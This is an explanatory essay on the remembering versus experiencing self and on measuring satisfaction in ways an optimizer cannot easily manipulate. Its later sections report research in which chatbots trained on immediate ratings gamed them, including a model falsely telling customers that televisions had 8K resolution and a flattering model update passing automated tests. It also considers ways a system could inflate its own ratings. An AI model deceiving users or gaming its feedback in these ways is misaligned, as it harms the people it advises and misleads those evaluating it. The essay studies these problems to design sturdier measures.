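Kahneman later leaned further toward the remembering self. "I am my remembering self," he wrote in a passage that The Marginalian (2011) quotes, adding that the experiencing self was "like a stranger to me." In an interview quoted in the blog post *daniel kahneman* (2017), he said that people want good memories, a good opinion of themselves and a good story about their life. This explains why objective happiness poorly describes what people want, but it does not show that they are right to want something else or that their memories are accurate.

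### What memories do for people afterwards

One argument for giving memory some weight is that people continue to enjoy or suffer from their memories after an experience ends. An article from the Association for Psychological Science quotes researchers who suggest that people may go on vacation partly because they will enjoy anticipating and remembering the trip for longer than the trip itself lasts.

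Kahneman and Riis give the example of a college graduation, which matters more than an ordinary morning because people look forward to it for years and often think of it afterwards. Someone who cares only about moments can accept this, because looking forward and remembering are also experiences, and a sum over a whole life includes them.

This matters in the colonoscopy case. The extra minutes add at most about 5 points of total pain. If the better memory spares the patient five minutes of worry at level 1 before the next appointment, that offsets the added pain, and if it spares an hour, the patient is much better off. So a doctor who wanted only to minimize bad feelings could have a reason to prolong the procedure. But the doctor would need evidence that patients worry less, and the colonoscopy trial recorded whether they returned, which does not show how they felt in the meantime.

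Memory also influences choices. In *What to Do on Spring Break?*, Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003) compared what students expected to feel on their spring-break trips, what they reported during them and what they remembered afterwards. Only remembered enjoyment directly predicted whether they wanted to go again. The students expected and remembered more good and more bad feelings than they reported on the trip. Wirtz and colleagues concluded that ratings made during an experience may better reflect what it was like, while later ratings may better predict what people will choose.

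This is a good reason to measure memories, but a weak reason to let them decide how well someone's life is going, since a distorted memory can lead to a bad choice. The same Association for Psychological Science article quotes a researcher's warning that people who constantly rewrite the past in a favorable light may repeat its mistakes. Remembering an experience as better than it was helps a patient who needs another cancer screening, but it hurts a diner if it leads them back to a bad restaurant.

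### Whether the order of a life matters

Another defense of the remembering self appeals to the story of a life. In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), the philosopher David Velleman imagines one life that begins with a deprived childhood and ends in success and a peaceful retirement, and another that begins blissfully and ends in misery. Even if every moment in one life corresponds to an equally good moment in the other, he expects most people to judge the improving life better. If they are right, a sum of moments cannot measure how good a life is, because the sum ignores order.

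Velleman argues that if the value of a life were a sum, every happy year would permanently raise the lowest total it could reach. But a reader of a biography's first chapters does not think the subject is already "fifteen years to the good."

Kahneman and Riis have the opposite intuition. They describe a 60-year-old woman about whom we know only that she was much happier in one decade of her life than in another, and see no compelling reason for the order of the decades to matter. They think the order of events matters only if it changes how the events feel, as with the tennis game and the lunch.

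The two examples conflict less than they seem to. Velleman also doubts that timing matters by itself. He thinks a politician choosing between ten successful years in his thirties and ten in his fifties might not care which he got, as long as he knew nothing else about his life. The politician would care once he learned that the later success would come at the end of a long struggle or that the early one would precede a collapse. Kahneman and Riis tell us nothing about the woman's story, so Velleman could share their indifference.

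Perhaps people give too much weight to endings, both when they prefer a life that improves and when they prefer a painful trial with a milder ending. Trout, in *Happy Endings and Illusions of Narrative Coherence*, discusses Velleman's view alongside the peak-end rule and the preference for a short life that ends at its height.

The peak-end rule does not explain another of Velleman's examples. In one version, a person has ten unhappy years of marriage and then a happy marriage to a new partner. In the other, the first marriage eventually works out. Velleman stipulates that the person feels equally good at each corresponding point in the two versions, so they have the same peak, ending and average. He still prefers the second version, in which the bad years led to something. Readers may not share this preference, but if they do, the peak-end rule is not the reason. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance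 of a Life's Shape*, treats the best explanation of such preferences as an open question.

Velleman's argument offers little support for relying on the ratings people give after a procedure or a hotel stay. He cares about how the events of a life are related, and a person can be wrong about that. An advertisement that makes someone remember disgusting orange juice as delicious has changed what the person believes, but the juice was still disgusting. The argument also fits a colonoscopy less well than a marriage, because a colonoscopy has much less of a story.

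### What a sum of moments leaves out

Alexandrova defends retrospection by arguing that people sometimes learn something relevant to judging their happiness only later. Kahneman's method assumes that the ratings they make at each moment contain all the information needed.

In one of Alexandrova's examples, a person is thrilled when a rival fails and is later ashamed of the reaction. Kahneman could reply that the shame is unpleasant and so lowers the total when it comes. Alexandrova thinks this misses the point, because the person may also decide that the thrill was never happiness. In another example, which she takes from the philosopher Wayne Sumner, a woman is happy with a partner who is secretly using her. When she finds out, she might say that she had been happy but not doing well, or that she had been both or neither. Alexandrova doesn't tell the woman which to choose, but objects to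 a measure that would settle the question without asking her.

She argues that the main reason to measure well-being by asking people is that each person is the best judge of their own well-being. Summing a person's experience moment by moment gives every moment equal weight, whether or not the person agrees. Mitrouchev makes the same objection. A mountaineer, for example, may call a grueling expedition the best time of her life.

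Kahneman and Riis partly answer this by pointing out that a record of moments can include more than pleasure and pain. People can also report whether they feel engaged, close to someone or bored. If the mountaineer was deeply absorbed during the climb, her record could show that. This reply doesn't help with the deceived woman, whose record would look the same if her partner had been honest.

Alexandrova accepts that overall judgments can depend on trivial things, such as the weather or the order of the questions. She proposes helping people reflect under better conditions. She also thinks the right measure depends on the situation. In a prison system, fairness may matter more than how anyone feels. For a painful procedure such as a colonoscopy, total pain may be all that matters. Her criticism is therefore compatible with using the sum in the kind of case where the evidence for peak-end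 memory is strongest.

### A holiday nobody will remember

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman asks readers to imagine that at the end of their next vacation, someone will destroy all their pictures and give them a drink that erases every memory of the trip. He then asks how this would change their plans and how much they would pay compared with a normal vacation. The blog post *The Unreliable Narrator* quotes the passage, and the blogger's first reaction was to wonder whether to go at all.

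Someone who counted only the feelings during a trip would pay full price even if the memory of it were going to be erased. Someone who counted feelings over a lifetime would pay less. As a rough calculation, suppose a week away has 100 waking hours, each 2 points better than an hour at home, for a gain of 200. Suppose the traveler would then spend five minutes a week for ten years enjoying the memory, at 3 points above their usual mood. That comes to about 43 hours and another 130 points. Erasing the memory reduces the total from 330 to 200, so the trip is still worth about 60% of a normal one.

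A person who would not go even for free seems to think the 100 hours are worth nothing without the memory. But they might value vacations for lasting effects that the drink would also remove, such as new skills or a closer friendship. The thought experiment can't distinguish these reasons unless it specifies what else the drink removes.

The thought experiment about the erased trip also can't settle whether the experiencing self or the remembering self should count. Kahneman and Riis hold that people can adopt only the remembering self's perspective when they think about their lives. If so, reluctance to pay for a trip that will be erased from memory shows how strong this perspective is, but not that it is correct.

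Replacing the vacation with a painful operation tests whether the reluctance is consistent. If the pleasure of a forgotten week is worth nothing, it is hard to see why pain should matter when a sedative such as midazolam erases the memory. Someone who dismisses the vacation but would object to the operation needs a reason to treat pleasure and pain differently.

### Whether pain differs from pleasure

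Broome suggests treating pain and enjoyment differently. He argues that pain is bad in itself, whoever has it and whenever it comes, so there should be as little of it as possible. Enjoyment, in his view, is good because it is good for the person who has it, so we should judge its value by how that person values it. If a concertgoer would rather leave after the best piece than stay for pleasant but duller music, Broome thinks she should have the shorter concert. He does not think a surgeon should prolong pain because the patient will later judge the whole procedure less bad.

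If spa customers rate a massage with two wonderful minutes above one that is moderately pleasant throughout, Broome's principle seems to favor the first massage, which is awkward because it may contain less than half the pleasure. He could reply that the spa's customers, unlike the concertgoer, do not know what they are giving up. Broome concedes that philosophers have not worked out a coherent account of the asymmetry between pain and pleasure.

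Beardman (2000), in *The choice between current and retrospective evaluations of pain*, rejects Broome's explanation and doubts the intuition behind it. She argues that Kahneman's results can be interpreted in other ways, each implying a different value that might matter when deciding for someone else. *Our choice between actual and remembered pain and our flawed preferences* (2000) agrees that preferring the longer pain need not be irrational and offers reasons from pain science. One possible interpretation is that people would accept a little extra pain to finish with a sense of relief. Some may well have that preference, but the students in the cold-water experiment seem to have misremembered the longer trial as milder.

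### Prolonging a procedure without telling the patient

A doctor who prolongs a procedure has to decide how to weigh pain against memory and what to tell the patient. Armitage sees two arguments for prolonging. Patients who return for screening may get earlier treatment, and a couple of extra minutes cost a hospital much less than treating advanced disease. Both arguments depend on patients returning, and the colonoscopy trial is weak evidence that they do.

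The main argument against adding pain to improve a patient's memory of a procedure is that the patient has not agreed to it. Doctors don't have to explain every decision, such as why patients must fast before surgery. But Armitage argues that doctors should explain more when a patient would find the decision more significant, and that patients are likely to find extra pain with no immediate clinical benefit significant. A doctor who says nothing replaces the patient's judgment with their own. Armitage also denies that this is a "nudge", a change in how choices are presented that leaves people free to choose otherwise, because patients cannot refuse something they don't know about.

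Redelmeier and colleagues report that the patients in the colonoscopy trial gave written consent, and an ethics committee approved the methods used to keep them from noticing which version of the procedure they were having. But consenting to an experiment is different from consenting to a hidden change in routine care.

Telling patients might spoil the effect, much as a placebo can stop working when people know what it is. Armitage calls for research on this. The cold-water experiment gives some reason for optimism, since the students' judgments of which trial was longer had little to do with which one they chose. But nobody had told them that the extra time was meant to improve their memory of the trial.

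Armitage also considers the doctrine of double effect, which is sometimes used to justify acts that foreseeably cause harm. It permits such an act if four conditions hold:

1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The doctor intends the good effect and does not intend the harm, even as a means.
3. The good effect is impossible without the harm.
4. The harm is not out of proportion to the good.

Armitage thinks the first condition probably holds, the second and third fail, and the fourth is unclear because patients would weigh the pain differently.

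The second condition is more debatable than he suggests. He says the doctor uses the prolonged pain as a means to a better memory, but the memory improves because the ending is mild, and a doctor would presumably be glad if the last few minutes did not hurt at all. On this view, the pain is a side effect. The third condition is a stronger objection, because a painkiller might produce an equally mild ending without the extra pain. If the added time is painless, as in the cervical-screening trial, the doctor has much less harm to justify, although patients may still want to know why the instrument is left in.

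Asking patients before the procedure would avoid some of these problems, because they could then weigh both the pain and the memory. In his lecture, Kahneman imagines asking someone who is already in intense pain, and *Preferring more pain to less* assumes that nobody would agree to prolong the procedure at that point. The same patient might later envy a friend whose doctor prolonged the procedure without asking and who remembers it as easier.

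### Where the positions agree

Suppose a clinic adds a few minutes of mild pain to a procedure, and the patient rates the procedure better because of it, never thinks about it again and never needs another. The patient has had more pain and gets no pleasure, relief or better decision in return. Broome and Armitage would object, and neither Velleman's argument nor Alexandrova's justifies the added pain. Anyone who approved would have to believe that a favorable rating is good in itself, and none of these writers claims that.

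They would presumably also reject changes that make an experience worse without improving the memory, as when a spa neglects the minutes that customers barely remember. They have no reason to oppose a stronger painkiller that improves both the experience and the memory.

Broome, Armitage and Alexandrova disagree about a patient who knows all the facts and still wants the longer procedure with the gentler ending. Broome's view counts against granting the request, because the longer procedure would add to the pain in the world. Armitage's main objection no longer applies once the patient consents. Alexandrova thinks pain may be all that matters in a colonoscopy, but also that the person concerned should have a say in what counts.

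False but comforting memories are an even harder case. Suppose an adult persuades a child that a painful injection hardly hurt. Alexandrova trusts later judgments because people may have reflected or learned something, and the child has done neither. Velleman's argument does not justify the deception either, because the child's story is false. The strongest defense is to add up the moments, since the child may spend many fewer hours dreading the next injection. Someone who counts only feelings has no objection in principle to falsifying a memory if doing so prevents more suffering than it causes.

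## Measures that are harder to manipulate

People who disagree about whether experience or memory should count can still agree that a single rating at the end is not enough, because it can't show when the two differ. The alternatives all take more work to collect, and an optimizer could exploit each of them too.

### Asking people while it happens

In experience sampling, researchers signal people at intervals, now usually by phone, and ask how they feel at that moment. A pleasant ending or a flattering follow-up message can't change an answer someone has already given.

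Asking each person one question can be enough to estimate the average experience. The massage with eight neutral minutes followed by two perfect ones has a peak-end score of 10. If the spa asks each customer once, in a randomly chosen minute, about 80% will answer 0 and 20% will answer 10, so the average answer will be about 2, the massage's true average. Individual answers vary a lot, but with 400 customers the estimate would usually be within 0.4 points of the truth.

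Ratings have to be collected at random times, because a spa that always asked in the last minute would get an average of 10. An app that controls its own questions could ask just after a win or a compliment, and a program that keeps whatever timing raises the scores would do this without anyone planning it. To prevent this, someone outside the business should choose the times, and the service shouldn't be able to predict them.

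The average rating also depends on who answers. Suppose five chatbot users would rate how they feel as 6 and five as 2, for an average of 4. If the unhappy five leave before they are asked, the average rises to 6, so a service could improve its score by driving dissatisfied people away. Tracking how many people left would reveal this, but not how they felt.

People can also give the same feeling different ratings. They may choose a higher number if the form mentions that most customers choose 8 or 9, and someone who has had many good massages may rate the next one more strictly. Randomly assigning customers to two versions of a service and asking both groups identical questions removes much of this problem. It doesn't help with comparisons over several years, because everyone's standards may drift in that time.

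The biggest drawback is the burden on respondents. Frequent questions interrupt whatever people are doing, which can make a massage or a conversation worse, and people who keep answering for weeks may differ from those who refuse or drop out.

### Reconstructing the previous day

Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2004) introduced the day reconstruction method in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience*. It avoids the interruptions by asking people about the previous day's episodes. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health lists 12 items in the questionnaire, four positive and eight negative, which people rate from 0 ("not at all") to 6.

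The table shows an invented day of 16 waking hours. The net score is the average of the positive feelings minus the average of the negative ones.

| Episode | Hours | Positive | Negative | Net | Strongest feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commuting | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −1.0 | negative |
| Work | 8 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | positive |
| Housework | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | negative |
| Dinner with friends | 1 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | positive |
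| Television | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | positive |

Multiplying each net score by its hours and adding the results gives 17.5, and dividing by 16 hours gives a duration-weighted score of about 1.1. A plain average of the five episodes would be 1.4, because it gives an hour of dinner the same weight as eight hours of work. Improving work by half a point raises the weighted score by 0.25, while the same improvement to dinner raises it by only 0.03.

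The weights matter because people spend most of their time on things they don't much enjoy. *New method measures emotional quality of daily experience* (2004), a University of Michigan press release about the method, reports that people spent 11.5 waking hours on work, housework and commuting, the activities they enjoyed least.

A second summary is the share of time people spend in unpleasant states. If an episode counts as unpleasant when its strongest feeling is negative, this person spent 3.5 of 16 hours, or 22%, in unpleasant episodes. This share is less sensitive to how people use the rating scale. If this person halved every rating, the duration-weighted score would halve, but the share would stay at 22% because the strongest feeling in each episode would be the same.

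The share, however, does not change when an unpleasant episode gets much worse. If the net score for commuting fell from −1 to −4, the share would stay at 22%, while the duration-weighted score would fall from 1.1 to 0.8. An employer judged only by the share would have no reason to improve the worst part of the day unless it could make that part pleasant.

Measuring a whole day also prevents a service from raising its score by taking up more of people's time. Suppose a chatbot keeps someone talking for an extra hour at a net score of 2, when they would otherwise have spent that hour with friends at 4.5. The sum over the conversation rises by 2, but the total for the day is 2.5 lower than it would have been.

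The 2004 study found that the reports of 909 employed women corresponded closely to established results from experience sampling. This supports using the method to describe groups, but it doesn't show that each woman's reconstruction matched what she had felt hour by hour.

The ratings are still retrospective reports, but they cover shorter periods. A person would probably list a massage as one episode and give it one rating, so the spa could still improve that rating with a good last minute. A message sent that evening could also affect the next day's answers. The method protects against duration neglect, but the peak-end rule can still affect the rating of each episode.

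### Waiting until people know the outcome

Someone rating a chatbot's shopping advice straight after the conversation doesn't yet know whether the product is any good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that the rating therefore depends on a prediction, which the chatbot can influence. Training on such ratings rewards answers that make people too optimistic. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it.

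The proposed remedy is to let the evaluator see what happened before giving a rating. Waiting for real outcomes is slow and sometimes risky for the people involved, so the method simulates them. One language model plays the customer and chooses what to buy, and a world model, which predicts consequences, then generates the result. The world model can make mistakes, but it doesn't have access to the chatbot's conversation with the customer, so the chatbot can't gain by distorting its predictions.

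The main experiments used a simulated store. Each customer needed a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chose between three products or bought nothing. Only the chatbot could see the full list of features. Liang and colleagues defined the customer's true utility as follows:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product without the required feature scores −1.
- Buying a product with the feature scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scores 1.

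Researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a small language model, on immediate ratings from simulated customers. On a scale from −1 to 1, the model's satisfaction rating reached 0.97 while true utility fell to −0.71. Every outcome except buying an unsuitable product scores at least 0, so at least 71% of the customers must have bought something that lacked a feature they needed. In one example, the model told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

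Training on hindsight ratings produced a lower satisfaction rating (0.41) but a positive true utility (0.18). When the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes, true utility was slightly lower (0.12) but still positive.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with chatbots based on Llama-3-8B, a newer small model. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on hindsight feedback. Participants rated the service before and after buyers learned whether the product met their needs. Buyers could then return it.

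| Result | Immediate-feedback chatbot | Hindsight chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen no meaningful difference between the chatbots, though the later rating showed a clear one. But the purchases were imaginary, the researchers assigned the participants' needs, and participants chose from a few set questions and read prewritten replies. The experiment is good evidence that people can recognize false claims about a product in hindsight, but weaker evidence about open-ended advice.

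*RLHS* also proves that longer hindsight makes feedback more accurate. Suppose rewards arrive step by step, each counts γ times as much as the one before, and the possible rewards span a range r. After N steps of hindsight, the estimated difference between two chatbots is wrong by at most γ^(N+1) × r / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and r = 1, the maximum error is 9 with no hindsight, about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50.

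The proof assumes that evaluators tend to prefer the outcome with the larger sum of rewards, but the cold-water experiment gives reason to doubt this. Hindsight can correct a wrong prediction about a television, but people looking back on a month of chatbot conversations may still judge them by the best one and the last one.

An optimizer could also exploit any consequences that evaluators don't see in hindsight. If they learn whether the television has the right resolution but not whether it breaks after a year, training doesn't discourage false claims about reliability. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss consequences that unfold in several stages.

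### Asking people to rate conversations again

A company can ask real users to rate a conversation again later. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) with a browser extension called BITE. The extension asked people for a rating when they finished a conversation with an AI system about a topic such as travel or homework. When they later opened a related email in Gmail, it showed them the conversation and asked them to rate it again.

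Over two weeks, the extension recorded 182 conversations by eight participants, who rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 fell. Accuracy ratings also mostly fell (20 of 23 changes), as did all 29 clarity ratings that changed, but only the change in trust was statistically significant (P = 0.045).

The test probably compared participants rather than single ratings, which would explain how 29 falls and no rises could be due to chance. Comparing participants would be sensible, since several ratings from one person aren't independent, but it would leave the study with at most eight data points per question. With five qualities tested, one result just under 0.05 is weak evidence.

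The interviews suggest why trust might fall. One participant confidently repeated a chatbot's description of a workplace policy to colleagues, one of whom explained that the employer had repealed it. Another said the repeated surveys had made them notice how readily the chatbot affirmed them, so the second rating partly measures the effect of the surveys.

An email is also a poor sign that anything has happened. About 69% of the recorded conversations concerned homework, and a message about an assignment doesn't mean the student has learned whether the answer was right. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and the possibility of hindsight bias, in which people who know how something turned out think they should have seen it coming.

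If a company trained a chatbot on second ratings, the chatbot could still influence those ratings before users gave them. For example, it might mention in its next conversation with a user how well the trip it planned had gone. The simulated outcomes in *RLHS* avoid this problem because the chatbot has no contact with the world model.

### Comparing a recommendation with the alternatives

A satisfied customer might have been happier somewhere else. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, propose that a recommendation system should estimate the net utility of an outing, meaning the enjoyment minus the cost of getting there, and stay silent when the estimate is poor. They give two rules:

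- **Positive utility probability:** recommend a place only if the chance that its net utility is at least zero exceeds a threshold.
- **Regret minimization:** recommend a place only if its expected net utility is close enough to that of the best alternative.

Suppose a restaurant across town offers enjoyment of 0.8 but the trip there subtracts 0.6, while a nearby café offers 0.5 and the trip subtracts 0.1. The restaurant's net utility is 0.2, so it would pass the first rule if the estimates are reliable. The café's is 0.4, so choosing the restaurant means a regret of 0.2, and a strict version of the second rule would reject the restaurant.

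Uğurel and Yabe tested the rules on 250 simulated travelers over 60 days and compared results on the last day. Mean net utility was 0.089 with standard recommendations, 0.242 with regret minimization, and 0.377 with a system that knew every traveler's preferences. Regret minimization closed about half the gap between the standard system and the fully informed one, less than the "roughly two-thirds" they claim. The share of travelers who did worse than they would have without recommendations fell from 39.7% to 31.3%. The system made no recommendation on 45% of occasions, which a business that earns money from bookings might not accept.

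An optimizer could get around both rules, because the system learns people's preferences from their satisfaction after each trip. If someone reports enjoying a distant restaurant, the system lowers its estimate of how much that person minds traveling. A memorable dessert could therefore make the system underestimate how much customers mind the drive. The simulation doesn't include this problem, because its travelers reported their actual utility, with some randomness, rather than distorted memories.

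The regret rule has another loophole. In the simulation, the system compares each place only with the others it would have suggested, not with everything the traveler might have done. A system rewarded for low measured regret could reduce it by suggesting worse alternatives.

### Labeling only the important moments

Some researchers use the peak-end rule to reduce the work of collecting data. Moon, Melhart and colleagues (2026), in *PREFAB*, studied people who label how excited they felt at each point in a recording of themselves playing a video game. Labeling a whole recording is tiring, so a model predicts where excitement will rise or fall sharply, people label only those clips, and a program fills in the rest. Moon and colleagues cite the peak-end rule as a reason to expect that this method loses little information.

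The peak-end rule describes which moments people give weight to when they look back, but that doesn't make it a good guide to what they felt in between. A system trained on labels based on the rule could also underweight ordinary moments, even though its record is supposed to correct that neglect. Moon and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

However, their method is much less selective than the peak-end rule. It chose about 11 clips per two-minute game, covering 68% of the recording, and included low points as well as high ones. It would probably catch the sudden improvement in the massage with two good minutes. It could more easily miss a slow decline, because a model trained on older sessions may not predict one, and nobody labels the parts where the model predicts no change.

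In a test with 25 participants and one game, the filled-in records agreed moderately well with full ones (0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the test used each person's full record to locate the clips, which is easier than predicting them. Participants found the method less tiring only when they could watch each clip before labeling it, and the extra viewing could make it take longer than labeling everything.

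### Keeping a measure out of training

An optimizer can exploit any score it works to raise, so one option is to keep a second measure that it doesn't optimize. The spa could still choose between massages by their ratings, but also ask a small random sample of customers, at a random minute of the massage, how they feel. If ratings rise while the sampled answers get worse, the manager knows that the ratings no longer reflect how customers feel during the massage.

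The human experiment in *RLHS* shows the value of keeping a measure out of training. Neither chatbot learned directly from true utility, so measuring it could reveal a difference that the immediate ratings had missed. But held-out measures detect only what someone has thought to measure, which is how the flattering GPT-4o update passed OpenAI's automated tests.

Held-out checks also become less independent with use. Suppose a company has 20 harmful versions of a service and each has a 5% chance of passing the check by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If the company rejects versions until one passes, it is optimizing for the check, only more slowly than for the rating. Using new customers for each test and limiting the number of attempts would help, but both make improvements slower and more expensive.

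### Penalizing influence on the report

A company could also subtract points for any increase in a rating that the experience doesn't explain. This is easiest when the increase comes from something done after the experience has ended. Suppose the spa sends a thank-you message to a random half of its customers before asking for a rating, and the average is 8 with the message and 7 without it. The massages were the same, so the message accounts for the whole difference. Subtracting the full point removes the gain from sending the message, but subtracting only half would still leave the spa with a higher rating.

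Endings are harder to penalize correctly, because a better last minute is also a real improvement. Making the last minute of the steady massage one point better can raise the rating by 0.55, but it raises average moment utility by only 0.1. The penalty should therefore remove about 0.45. Calculating it requires moment ratings, which have problems with timing, missing answers and shifting scales. A system could also evade the penalty by influencing the moment ratings.

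Some influence on memory is legitimate. A nurse who tells a patient that the test found nothing wrong may lead the patient to remember the procedure as less unpleasant, and a parent may correct a child who remembers an injection as worse than it was. Penalizing every change to memory would discourage both. If honest and helpful messages were exempt, someone would have to judge which ones qualify, and an optimizer would keep any misleading message that person missed.
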